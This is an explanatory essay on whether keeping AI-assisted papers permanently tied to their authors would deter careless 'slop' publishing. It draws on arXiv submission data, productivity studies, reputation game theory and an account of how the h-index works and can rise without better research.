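# Would lasting author accountability deter AI-generated scientific slop? Reputation, the h-index and the incentives to publish

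## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Lasting author accountability is a proposed remedy for scientific slop, which is papers that people produce with AI at little effort and publish without adequate checking. Under the proposal, a paper stays publicly linked to its real authors for years, so whatever others later find out about it affects them. A researcher's career depends heavily on reputation. If a worthless paper could damage its authors' reputations, they would have a reason to check it properly before publishing, or not to publish it.

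The proposal responds to a sharp drop in the time and effort needed to produce a paper. Writing up a study used to take weeks at least, which limited how many bad papers anybody could produce. Barnett and Spick (2026), in *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop*, report that a plausible and entirely new paper now takes 30 minutes, with no human needed to choose the hypothesis or interpret the results. Judging a paper hasn't become easier in the same way. Journals still rely on peer review, in which other researchers, usually unpaid, read a manuscript and advise the editor. Preprint servers, the public archives that post papers before or without peer review, do a lighter check. The largest, arXiv, relies on volunteer moderators. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026), a blog post, quotes the physicist Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of arXiv, as saying that moderators often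 can't recognize slop from reading the abstract, or even from skimming the full text.

### What counts as slop

What makes a paper slop is the missing check. AI mostly explains why there is so much of it.

A researcher who did all the checking the claims required and still got the answer wrong has made an honest error, and science has to tolerate some of those. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, as when someone invents data. Someone who publishes a paper written by a language model without opening the references has published slop, but hasn't committed fraud if they sincerely believe what it says. The broader term "careless paper" covers any paper whose authors skipped the checking its claims required, including the many that researchers wrote by hand.

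Paper mills are businesses that manufacture papers and sell authorship on them. Many of their papers are slop, since nobody checked them, but they also raise a separate difficulty because the named author bought the place and may never have seen the data. Barnett and Spick write that mills now use AI and templates to try one combination of variables after another in large open health datasets, and that an authorship slot can sell for thousands of dollars. They estimate that for some datasets, mass-manufactured papers outnumber legitimate ones by ten to one.

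The most recognisable sign of slop is the hallucinated reference, a language model's citation of a work that does not exist. In *Integrity under pressure*, an editorial in a science communication journal, Joubert and Riedlinger (2026) explain that these references look convincing because the author names sound real, the journal may exist, and the link sometimes leads to a real but unrelated paper. Looking up a reference takes a minute, so an invented one is good evidence that the authors didn't check it. A list with no invented references is much weaker evidence that they checked the rest of the paper, since an author can check the references and nothing else.

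Joubert and Riedlinger also insist that using AI is not in itself unethical. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, had an AI agent collect data on arXiv submissions, analyse them and draft the paper. This took under four hours and some 60 interactions, and he estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week. He chose the questions, reviewed the analysis and states in the paper that he is responsible for the content. Such work is not sloppy, because low effort is a warning sign only when authors also skimp on checking.

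Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe a harder case in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. They gave groups of AI agents a field to work in but no scientific ideas, and within weeks had more notes, paper drafts and proofs than they could review in months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and they call the output "not noise". They released it openly as unedited and largely unreviewed. If they had instead signed the drafts and sent them to journals as finished papers, those papers would have been careless, even if most of the results were right. They argue that every publication system assumes the author has checked the work before reviewers take a second look. When one person can produce more than they can read, that first check is missing, and more reviewing doesn't replace it.

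### What an author's name is for

Listing someone as an author gives them credit for a paper and tells readers that they accept responsibility for its contents. The usual rules of authorship tie the two together. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose criteria many journals follow, even well outside medicine, sets four conditions for an author: a substantial contribution to the work, a part in drafting or critically revising the text, approval of the final version, and agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work. It excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot accept that responsibility. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, sets a shorter minimum, which Joubert and Riedlinger summarise as a substantial contribution plus accountability for the work and its presentation.

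Authors get credit for a paper on the day it appears, when it goes onto their CVs. Their responsibility for it has consequences only if somebody finds a flaw and says so publicly, and the news reaches people whose opinion matters to them. That can take a long time. Joubert and Riedlinger point out that reviewers are not there to audit reference lists. Reviewers are not there to audit raw data and code either, and many never open them. Serious flaws often come to light when another group tries to build on the result.

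The words "for years" matter because a problem may be discovered long after a paper has helped its author. Imagine a doctoral student who posts several unchecked papers in 2026 and wins a research job in 2027 partly because of them. In 2030, when the student is applying for a permanent post, a reader discovers that one of the papers rests on numbers that a language model made up. The journal may issue a retraction, a public notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper. The student still loses nothing if nobody connects the notice with them, but if the hiring committee sees it, the paper will have done the student more harm than good. The student could have foreseen this in 2026, and that matters because a penalty deters only people who expect it.

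The proposal therefore requires more than a signature. Each paper must stay linked to its author through changes of employer and sometimes of name, and that author must be a real person, which some named authors are not. The author must also still have something to lose when the flaw surfaces, which is probably not true of a student who has left research for a bank in 2030.

### How much more is being published

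The clearest numbers come from arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists share papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,152 submissions that October, although arXiv had by then limited each submitter to two new papers a month.

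These figures count papers submitted, and some growth is normal. Contaldi puts arXiv's long-run growth rate at about 9% a year, which from the 2024 figure would have given roughly 24,400 submissions in September 2026. AI-written text accounts for only part of the other 16,000 or so. Until late 2025, the extra growth came from computer science, where AI research was booming, while papers with no computer science listing grew at an ordinary 8% a year. From December 2025, shortly after companies released models that could work unsupervised for long stretches, submissions in those other fields ran 17% above their trend.

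Mathematics grew most, from 3,945 papers in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later, excluding those also listed under computer science. Boboris describes a sharp rise in submissions per author. In mathematics, though, Contaldi attributes 67% of the growth to a larger number of distinct authors and only 18% to higher output per author, with smaller teams accounting for the rest. This makes reputation harder to use as a deterrent, because thousands of people adding a paper or two each are harder to spot than a handful submitting many papers each. But responsibility is clearer when a paper has only one author, and single-author papers in mathematics rose by 70% between the first nine months of 2025 and the same period in 2026.

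None of this measures quality, as Contaldi says himself. Some of the additional work in mathematics is surely good. Gusev and Bernal Neira, for example, describe how AI agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid, with the proof formalised in software that checks every step. Other additional work is surely poor. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that arXiv complained in its announcement about thin papers and "salami" papers, in which authors slice one study into several submissions. But salami slicing is older than language models, and each slice may be accurate.

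In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran an AI-text detector over the abstracts of about 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). They dated each author's adoption of AI from their first flagged abstract, then compared that author's output with that of similar authors who were never flagged. After adoption, output was 36.2% higher on arXiv, 52.9% higher on bioRxiv and 59.8% higher on SSRN.

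Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that the dating rule can create an apparent rise in output where there is none. Suppose a detector flags papers at random, each with probability *p*. An author who submits *n* papers in a month then has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of getting at least one flag. First flags therefore tend to fall in busy months, and the month just before, which by definition had no flag, tends to be slow. Compared with that slow month, ordinary later months look productive. In their simplest example, later output appears higher by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*), so a detector that flags one paper in ten at random would produce an apparent 11% increase. When they tried this on real arXiv data, flagging abstracts that contained the word "data", "paper" or "find", the average effect was as large as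 with the AI detector.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted that the artefact exists but disputed its size. They compared their detector with random flags that fired exactly as often, and the detector still showed output about 13% higher. A conservative comparison, whose control group included authors who would adopt AI later, reduced the difference to about 7%. They do not claim that AI caused it, since people who take up new tools may have been getting busier anyway. The association is probably real but well below the original 36% for arXiv. It also reflects the models of 2023 and early 2024, which could polish a draft but not carry out a study alone, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect today.

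Higher output per author isn't the same as slop either. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest increases among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, up to 89.3% on bioRxiv, and AI may simply have spared many of them the work of writing in a second language. Their more worrying result is that more complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for papers written without AI, but a worse chance for AI-assisted papers. Polished language used to be weak evidence that the authors had made an effort. It no longer is, so readers have more reason to care who wrote a paper and how their earlier papers fared.

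Assessing quality requires people who read the submissions. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used editors' decisions at *Organization Science*, a leading management journal. They scored the abstracts of 6,957 manuscripts, submitted from January 2021 to February 2026, with a commercial AI detector and compared the scores with those decisions. Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than in the equally long period before, but this is not a clean before-and-after comparison because ChatGPT was already available for a full year of the earlier period. The number of manuscripts with little or no AI text fell, while every category with more AI text grew.

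Editors rejected 44% of the manuscripts with the lowest AI scores without sending them to reviewers, and 70% of those scoring above 70%. They invited revisions for 12% of the first group and 3% of the second. Manuscripts with a modest amount of AI text, scoring between 15% and 30%, did as well as those with almost none. These decisions are better evidence of slop than any count of papers, but they reflect what editors at one journal wanted, and editors may reject a carefully checked paper because it is dull.

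When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer predicted the editors' decision. Few people submit often enough to a single journal for that comparison to be precise. If the result holds up, weak papers are due more to particular authors than to the tool, so an author's record would be worth consulting.

Rejecting papers also takes editors' work. The journal went from six deputy editors to eleven, and from about 30 senior editors to about 60, largely to cope with the volume of submissions. Lasting accountability, as usually stated, does nothing to reduce this work because it applies only to published papers. A rejected manuscript leaves no public trace, and its authors can send it to another journal.

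### Why people publish what they have not checked

Academic careers depend largely on publications. A committee with a hundred applicants for one post can't read everything they have written, so it looks at how many papers each has published, in which journals, and how often other papers cite them. These measures are sometimes condensed into a single number such as the h-index. Promotion panels and grant agencies rely on similar information. Barnett and Spick complain of researchers who win fellowships on the length of their CV rather than its quality, and of medical students who collect conference submissions to improve their credentials.

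Gartenberg and colleagues looked for this pressure in their own data. Many business schools count publications in a fixed list of 24 journals, including *Organization Science*, and some pay bonuses for them. The editors identified 48 schools whose output in the listed journals had grown most after a ranking based on the list appeared in 2005. They matched each with a school that had published about as much before the ranking but whose output had grown less afterwards. After ChatGPT's release, the schools that had responded more to the ranking increased their submissions more, by about one extra manuscript per school every ten months, and the increase came from manuscripts with noticeable AI text. The effect is small, and it weakens when the comparison leaves out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong. The editors also call their measure of incentives noisy. Still, the result is what one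 would expect if people rely more on AI to write papers when the rewards for publishing are larger.

Authors already sign their papers, and under the ICMJE's rules they agree to be accountable for them. A paper on arXiv stays in the public record permanently with their names on it, yet CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv has had to add a one-year suspension for people who submit unchecked AI output. Signing may well have prevented some slop, since nobody can count the papers that authors were too nervous to submit. But a great many people have evidently decided that putting their name on a paper they hadn't checked was worth the risk.

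## Under what conditions should a lasting reputation deter careless papers?

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much an author stands to gain, how much they could lose, and how likely and how distant the loss is. Let *G* be the gain to the author's career from publishing a careless paper, over and above the best thing they could have done instead. Let *p* be the chance that somebody finds the paper's flaws, and *a* the chance that the blame then reaches the person responsible. *L* is what that person loses if it does, in the same units as *G*. People also care less about a loss that is years away. Call the weight they give to a loss one year from now δ, a number slightly below 1, and let *T* be the number of years until discovery. The careless paper is a bad bet when

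*p* × *a* × *L* × δ^*T* > *G*

This is the deterrence condition. It is ordinary cost-benefit arithmetic, applied to what the author believes on the day of submission.

Some made-up numbers show how these factors combine. In this example, an author gains 1 from a careless paper and would lose 20 from public blame. Readers find the flaws in one careless paper out of ten (*p* = 0.1), the blame reaches the right person four times out of five (*a* = 0.8), and the author discounts the future by 10% a year (δ = 0.9). With immediate discovery, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6, so the paper isn't worth publishing. If discovery takes two years, the expected loss is 1.30, which still exceeds the gain. The loss falls to the level of the gain at about four and a half years. At five years it is 0.94, and a calculating author publishes.

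Because the terms multiply, one small term can make the expected loss too small to deter. Lasting accountability mostly raises *a*, by keeping the paper tied to the right person, and *L*, by making sure that late discovery still matters. Raising *a* to 1 in the five-year case lifts the expected loss to 1.18, which is enough to deter. But a name on a paper doesn't help anyone find its flaws. If *p* falls to 0.05, the expected loss is only 0.8 even when discovery is immediate, and perfect attribution only makes it equal to the gain.

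Careful papers have flaws too, which weakens the incentive further to the extent that readers can't tell carelessness from bad luck. Suppose readers find flaws in 4% of careful papers and treat those authors just as harshly. Checking then lowers the risk of exposure from 10% to 4%, which saves the author 0.06 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.96, slightly less than the gain from skipping the checks.

AI has also raised *G*, even where the rewards for publishing haven't changed, because the alternative to a careless paper is usually a careful version of the same paper, which now takes relatively more time. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, describes a toy calculation by the mathematician Terence Tao. In his example, solving a hard problem without AI takes six months and writing it up properly takes one more. Most authors who have already done that much work will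 write it up properly. Tao then supposes that AI cuts the solving to a day but the writing-up only to three weeks. Solutions rise from 100 to 5,000 and careful write-ups from 90 to 500, so 90% of the literature is badly written even though there is more careful work than before.

Tao was talking about exposition, but the same applies to checking. Skipping the slow, careful part used to save a seventh of the work and now saves nearly all of it. One person could now produce about twenty careless papers in the time a careful one takes.

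### Twenty careless papers can pay when one does not

Someone who publishes twenty careless papers faces different odds from someone who publishes one, because a person can't lose the same reputation twice. Keep the numbers from before, with no delay, and suppose the author loses 20 once, however many of the papers come to light. The chance that readers find flaws in at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If the blame then reaches the author with probability 0.8, the expected loss is about 14. The gain is 20. So the twenty papers are worth publishing, although a single one would not have been. (If the blame has a separate chance of sticking for each paper, the expected loss is about 16, which doesn't change the answer.)

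With these numbers, the total gain from careless papers overtakes the expected loss at eleven papers. The deterrent weakens before that point, and for someone who already has five careless papers in print, a sixth adds more gain than risk. Reputation is therefore better at keeping people from starting than at getting them to stop. Since the author can never lose more than 20, even certain exposure and perfect attribution wouldn't be enough to deter someone from publishing more than twenty such papers.

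This result depends on losing the reputation all at once. If every exposed paper took away another 20, the expected loss from twenty papers would be 32, and publishing more would not protect the author. The real loss probably falls between these two cases, since colleagues who already have a low opinion of an author can't think much less of them after another retraction. Publishing more can also raise *p*, because a suspiciously long publication list may prompt somebody to check it, and readers who catch one bad paper may go through the author's others. But AI lets an author collect the gain from twenty papers in a few weeks, before anyone has had time to read the first.

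### Why a reputation disciplines anyone

Economists found it hard to explain why a rational person would make sacrifices to protect a reputation. In the standard puzzle, from Reinhard Selten, a chain store faces a possible competitor in one town after another. A price war against a newcomer costs the store money but might deter the others. In the last town there is nobody left to deter, so the store gives in. Everyone can foresee that, so a price war in the second-to-last town achieves nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

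Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt changes this. Suppose the competitors think there is a 1 in 10 chance that this store enjoys price wars. An ordinary store now has a reason to fight, because giving in once would show that it is ordinary and invite the other competitors in. In their worked example, competitors stay away until only three towns are left, however many there were at the start. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, similarly found that a costly fight against early rivals can be rational because it deters later ones.

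The same reasoning applies if we replace towns with papers. Readers can't tell a researcher who checks everything out of conviction from one who checks only because it is in their interest. The calculating researcher does well to imitate the conscientious one, since a single lapse would reveal the difference. This is encouraging because it requires only a few conscientious people, or even just the belief that there are some. But research is far from the conditions in Kreps and Wilson's model, where competitors see every earlier move immediately and without error. In terms of the deterrence condition, *p* and *a* are both 1 in their model and *T* is zero.

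Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), the classic paper on career concerns, suggests a milder kind of pressure. In his model, nobody knows a manager's ability for certain. Employers see only results, which depend on ability, effort and luck, and they set future pay according to the ability they infer. The manager therefore works hard to look able. This incentive is strongest early in a career and fades as the record grows, because one more result hardly changes what employers believe. For research, that would make *L* large for a newcomer and small for a professor with two hundred sound papers.

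The two accounts differ on how much damage one bad paper does. In Kreps and Wilson's game, a single lapse proves the author careless, while in Holmström's model it is one noisy observation among many. Which account is closer to the truth depends on the flaw. Anyone can get a result wrong, so readers will probably weigh such an error against the rest of the record, but a hallucinated reference is much harder to excuse. Reputation should therefore work best against carelessness that is easy to recognise, but unfortunately this is often also the easiest kind to clean up.

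### When a new name is cheap

A reputation can't deter someone who can abandon it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when anyone can take a new name for free. They had the early internet in mind, where a woman whom one support group had exposed as a fake patient reappeared in others with a new story.

In their model, strangers meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate. Two cooperators get 1 each. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. Two players who cheat each other get nothing. Everyone can see the record attached to each name. With permanent names, full cooperation can last as long as no more than half the players leave each round. Players sustain it by cooperating with newcomers and punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. This doesn't work if players can change names freely,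 because a cheat can take the 2 and return under a new name to be treated well as a newcomer. The players could agree to stop cooperating for good after one act of cheating, but then a single mistake would permanently end cooperation for everyone.

A harsher custom does survive, in which newcomers "pay their dues" by putting up with bad treatment from established players until they have built a record. Taking a new name then means going through that treatment again, so people look after the name they have. Friedman and Resnick proved that if a few players are malicious, or if well-meaning players sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement can achieve substantially more cooperation than this one. Honest newcomers are treated badly too, because nobody can distinguish them from old cheats using new names.

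This limits *L*, because nobody can lose more than the effort of starting again under another name. If the effort of building a new scientific identity is equivalent to a loss of 5, a penalty of 20 is reduced to 5, and the expected loss in the first example drops from 1.6 to 0.4. The same reasoning suggests that researchers in a field that can't keep track of its offenders will become suspicious of everyone without a record, including a doctoral student with a good first paper.

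Friedman and Resnick consider two remedies, an entry fee and a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. The fee makes new names costly, but it also shuts out people who can't afford it. With the identifier, an authority issues each person exactly one per community and need not reveal who they are. So accountability requires a name that its owner can't replace, but it needn't be a legal name. The difference between a permanent name and a legal one matters less in research than online, since an author who wants a job has to claim the papers eventually.

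### Authors who leave, and authors who share the blame

In Kreps and Wilson's game, reputation stops working near the end, when too little future is left to protect. Friedman and Resnick avoid this by assuming players don't know when they will leave, and they note that people who choose when to leave have a reason to cheat just before they do. When people don't choose, the possibility of leaving acts like extra impatience. If one researcher in ten leaves each year and stops caring about the loss, the yearly discount factor in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.81. The longest delay that still deters then shrinks from about four and a half years to just over two.

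People who are certain to leave research have little to lose from a careless paper, but often little to gain either, since another paper is of little use to a future banker. A lasting reputation most clearly fails to deter people who benefit from a paper first and then leave. Barnett and Spick's medical students, who gather conference submissions to improve their credentials, are an example if they go on to practise medicine and never do research again.

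Large teams weaken deterrence in another way. Each co-author can usually list the whole paper on a CV, so the credit hardly shrinks as the team grows, but the blame may. Suppose readers can't tell who was careless and divide the blame evenly. In the example, deterrence then fails with only two authors, because each expects to lose 0.8 in return for a gain of 1. With twenty authors, each expects to lose 0.08. Co-authors also have less reason to check the paper, since one who spends a week checking gives up the whole week while most of the benefit goes to the others.

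One answer is to hold every author fully responsible, as the ICMJE's authorship rules already do in theory. That would restore each author's expected loss to 1.6 and make people choosier about their collaborators. But it would also punish a statistician for a chemist's invented measurements, which the statistician could not have checked, and prevent some useful collaborations.

### How cheap papers change the odds

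So far *p* has stayed the same while papers became easier to produce. Several theoretical models from 2026 imply that *p* will change. Their conclusions follow from assumptions, and the numbers in their worked examples only illustrate how a mechanism works.

The simplest argument compares the checking a field needs with the checking it can do. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) calculates the need by multiplying the number of incoming claims by the work of checking one properly. Once the need exceeds the field's capacity, the chance that any one claim gets a proper check is the capacity divided by the need, so doubling the claims with the same reviewers halves the chance. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled between September 2024 and September 2026. If that halved *p* in the example, even immediate discovery would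 no longer deter careless papers.

You and colleagues also model an author who divides effort between being right and looking right. Looking right helps only when nobody checks properly, so its return is (1 − *q*) × γ, where *q* is the chance of a proper check and γ measures how well polishing works. When this exceeds the return on even the first hour of honest work, the author puts no effort into being right. A venue's past prestige doesn't prevent this, because it reflects the conditions under which reviewers judged earlier papers. But *q* covers only checks before acceptance. Readers can still find flaws later, so *p* should fall by less than *q* does.

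Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, adds that the supply of reviewing may shrink. In this model, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only a submission's scope, roughly how much it attempts, and uses that to decide how deeply reviewers should examine it. When ambitious papers took a lot of work to produce, weak researchers rarely found it worthwhile to imitate strong ones. AI makes the imitation easy. The editor can demand still broader papers, but reviewers have to read all the extra material, and Achim proves that preserving a given advantage for strong papers eventually takes more reviewing time than any fixed limit allows.

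An editor in this position gives strong papers too little scrutiny and weak papers too much. Reviewers volunteer because they want to contribute to science, and when an hour of their time achieves less, they offer fewer hours. Past some level of technology, both reviewing time and the amount of verified knowledge stop rising and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. In the deterrence condition, this lowers *p* and raises *G* for weak authors, who can now pass for strong ones.

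Lasting names could also help editors decide what to read, even if they deterred nobody. In Achim's model, making research easier to produce would do no harm if the editor could see quality directly, and reliable information about quality becomes more valuable as papers become easier to produce. An author's record could supply some of that information, but the information has to be hard to manipulate, which rules out a simple count of past papers.

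Some slop contains no errors to find. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, distinguish papers that are wrong from papers that are correct but trivial. Automated checks can catch many of the wrong papers but, by assumption, none of the trivial ones, which contain nothing invalid. If AI reduces technical errors while multiplying trivial papers, more and more slop will have a *p* close to zero, and the size of *L* won't matter for those papers.

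In their model, someone submits junk whenever the value of reaching human review, multiplied by the chance of getting past the automated screen, exceeds the cost of producing the paper. As that cost approaches zero, almost any chance of getting through makes submitting worthwhile. This is probably the best theoretical argument for penalties, because rejection leaves authors where they started, and only a consequence that makes them worse off can deter someone whose paper cost them nothing.

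Two further results from Bichler and Gopal bear on *G*. First, a journal encourages solid work only if its reviewers' taste for polish stays below a certain limit, and that limit falls as polish takes less effort to produce. Reviewers who did no harm in 2020 could therefore be rewarding the wrong papers now, even if their taste hasn't changed. Second, the value of publishing in a journal depends on the share of its papers that are genuine. In their numerical example, 97% of genuine authors submit to the journal when the amount of junk is a tenth of what those authors could send. At four tenths, 73% still do. Near seven tenths, participation drops abruptly from about 29% to zero, because the journal's approval is no longer worth the wait. *G* would then disappear too, but only because publishing there had become worthless for everyone.

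Automated screening can lower *G* more gently. In Fourie (2026), *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, expert reviewers reach only some of the submissions, one in four in the running example, and a cheap automated tool may screen the rest. Readers see the same stamp of approval whether experts or the tool checked the paper. Once authors can run the tool themselves and only some of them fix what it flags, the value of the stamp depends on the cost of getting past the tool. In the example, it equals any fee the author pays to display the stamp plus four thirds of the cost of the fixes. As AI makes the fixes cheaper, the stamp is worth less, so careless authors gain less by obtaining it, and careful authors lose the same amount.

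A careless author's gain also depends on how everyone else behaves. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model authors who choose between exploratory research and research designed to get accepted, and reviewers who choose between careful assessment and judging by surface signs. Work designed for acceptance may be accurate, so it isn't necessarily careless, but the incentives are similar. An acceptance adds 1 to an author's return, while doing exploratory work subtracts 0.2 and doing work designed for acceptance subtracts 0.1. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of the others, while superficial reviewers accept 45% of exploratory papers and 65% of the others.

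The acceptance-oriented author comes out 0.1 behind under careful review, so *G* is negative and no penalty is needed, but 0.3 ahead under superficial review. Authors switch to writing for acceptance once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. Reviewers switch to superficial review once more than half of the authors write for acceptance, because the workload makes careful reading too burdensome. The two habits reinforce each other, and the community settles into one of two stable states. Both states publish the same number of papers, but the scientific value per submission is 0.65 in the good state and 0.39 in the bad one.

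With these numbers, a penalty with an expected loss of more than 0.3 per paper would turn authors away from acceptance-oriented work even if every review were superficial. Liu and colleagues studied other remedies and found that the bad state also ends if careful audits decide more than 75% of cases, or if careful reviewers receive a reward above 0.2. The reward can be temporary if it lasts until the good habits sustain themselves. A period of strict penalties might also have a lasting benefit. All of this becomes harder if acceptance-oriented authors produce more papers. When they produce two for every exploratory one, the good state is no longer stable, because two tries worth 0.35 each are worth more than one worth 0.45.

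In the models of Achim, Bichler and Gopal, and Liu and colleagues, authors weigh rewards against the cost of producing a paper, but a bad paper never harms its author later. In effect, the models set *L* to zero. Their results are therefore no evidence that lasting accountability would fail, though they do suggest that it would have to work against a falling *p* and, at least until journals lose their credibility, a rising *G*.

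### Will readers rely more on names?

The main reason to expect a larger *L* is that readers who can't check everything have to decide whom to believe. Saunders predicts that people will start "trusting names instead of work" wherever machines can't check the work. Researchers would then lose more by damaging a good reputation.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models an author's reputation as the probability that their papers are correct. A reader can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. Checking is worthwhile only for authors with middling reputations, because it is unlikely to turn up a correct paper by someone with a very poor reputation or an error by someone with an excellent one. As papers become easier to write, readers must divide the same attention among more of them, and the range of reputations for which checking is worthwhile narrows from both sides.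 In the limit, it disappears. If a wrong result does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, readers then trust every author whose papers are correct at least two thirds of the time and ignore everyone else.

Some evidence suggests that names already count for this much. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022), who sent referees the same paper with different authors listed. Among referees who saw only a junior co-author's name, 65% wanted to reject the paper. The share fell to 48% among those who saw no name, and to 23% among those who saw only the name of a co-author with a Nobel Prize. AI reviewers may have a similar bias. In *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026), four of five AI models rated the same submissions higher when the stated author reputation was higher.

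So *L* should rise for people with something to lose, but *p* falls for the same people because readers have stopped checking them. Authors whom everybody ignores have no reputation to protect. If *L* doubles and *p* halves, the deterrent stays the same. *L* also has a limit, since nobody can lose more than a whole career, whereas the share of papers that readers check in Kuhle's model falls to zero. Taken literally, the model implies that greater reliance on names eventually makes them a weaker deterrent to carelessness.

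That is too pessimistic in one respect. Kuhle leaves out that readers who trust a paper also use it, and using it can still expose its errors. He also keeps reputations fixed, so his established authors can't lose theirs however many bad papers they publish.

The process can also run in reverse. Kuhle shows that if AI makes checking easier faster than it makes writing easier, readers check established authors again and start reading outsiders. Lasting names would make such progress more valuable, because people could use better tools to check old papers whose authors are still around. Suppose an author in 2026 expects that by 2031 software will find the flaws in 30% of careless papers. With the other numbers from the first example unchanged, the expected loss after five years rises from 0.94 to 2.8, so a careless paper is not worth the risk.

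Even so, losing readers punishes only authors who need them. In Kuhle's model, authors benefit when someone uses their paper, and they benefit separately from merely having published it, "for example from publication counts in hiring". Authors whom everyone ignores still get the second benefit, so they keep writing, and they write more as writing becomes easier.

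## How does the h-index work, and how can it rise without better research?

Counting papers is a crude way to judge researchers, because anyone can publish work that nobody uses. The h-index is the best-known single-number alternative. Jorge Hirsch, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed it in 2005 to help committees compare people competing for the same job, promotion or grant. *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* defines it this way: a researcher has index h if h of their papers have at least h citations each and the rest have no more than h.

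An author whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4, because four of the papers have at least four citations each but there aren't five with at least five. If the author publishes twenty more papers and nobody cites them, the index stays at 4. If the author then writes two more papers that each cite the fourth and fifth papers on the original list, those two rise to 6 and 5 citations. Five papers now have at least five citations, so h rises to 5 without anyone else needing to read the new work.

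Hirsch also estimated how h relates to an author's total citations. The total must be at least h², since h papers have at least h citations each. It is usually much larger, because an author's best papers have far more than h citations and the weaker ones have some too. Among the physicists he looked at, the total was between 3 and 5 times h². An h-index of 20 therefore suggests roughly 1,200 to 2,000 citations.

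### A number that does not go down

The twenty uncited papers in the example did not lower the author's h-index. Papers and citations only accumulate, so h, as Hirsch wrote, "cannot decrease with time". A citation also counts the same whether the reader builds on the paper or explains why it is wrong, so a bad paper can raise h if enough people cite it to criticize it. In the deterrence condition, the h-index can therefore add to the gain *G* from a careless paper, but it adds nothing to the loss *L* when readers find the flaws.

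The one exception is a database that deletes a paper after a retraction, and even then the author's h-index falls by at most one. Suppose an author has an h-index of 20, and the database removes one of the twenty papers that count toward it, along with that paper's citations to the author's other work. The remaining nineteen papers had at least 20 citations each, and each loses at most one, so the h-index can't fall below 19.

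Hirsch considered using the average number of citations per paper, which a worthless paper would lower. In the example, the first five papers average 6 citations, and adding the twenty uncited ones brings the average down to 1.2. He decided against it partly because it "rewards low productivity, penalizes high productivity". The objection is fair, because an author would be penalized for publishing a sound but unexciting negative result, and an uncited paper isn't necessarily a careless one. But because the h-index ignores uncited papers, a committee looking only at an h-index of 20 can't tell whether the author wrote 25 papers or 500.

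In *Quantitative Research Assessment*, Ioannidis and Maniadis would bring back average citations per paper as a check. They compare two scientists with 1,000 citations each, one from 100 papers and the other from 1,000, and suggest that the second is probably publishing very trivial work. But they don't want to limit how much anyone publishes, because researchers would then publish their striking results and leave the dull ones unpublished.

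Volume does help, up to a point. In a simple model of Hirsch's, a researcher publishes *p* papers a year, and each paper gains *c* citations in every later year. After *n* years,

h = *n* × *cp* / (*c* + *p*)

Swapping *c* and *p* in this formula doesn't change the answer. Someone who writes two papers a year that gain six citations a year each will have an h-index of 15 after ten years, and so will someone who writes six papers a year that gain two each. If each paper gains only two citations a year, even the oldest will have only about 20 after a decade, so h can't exceed that however much the author writes. Papers that nobody cites add nothing, so slop raises an author's h-index only if somebody cites it or if it cites the author's other papers, neither of which is hard to arrange.

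### What else the index leaves out

Hirsch himself listed most of the faults critics have raised since. Citation habits differ between fields. The highest h-index he found among physicists was 110, while the ten highly cited life scientists he checked ranged from 120 to 191. Older researchers have had more time to collect citations, so he suggested dividing h by the number of years since their first paper. He thought a result of about 1 indicated a successful physicist and about 2 an outstanding one. Everyone on a paper gets full credit for its citations, which raises the h-index of people who work in large teams.

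The index also undervalues authors with a few very important papers. *Recursive index for assessing value added of individual scientific publications* (2024) gives the example of Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but has an h-index between 18 and 21. Hirsch had suggested that about 18 might be typical for promotion to full professor at a major American research university, though he attached "large error bars" to such figures and warned against relying on a single number in decisions as serious as tenure.

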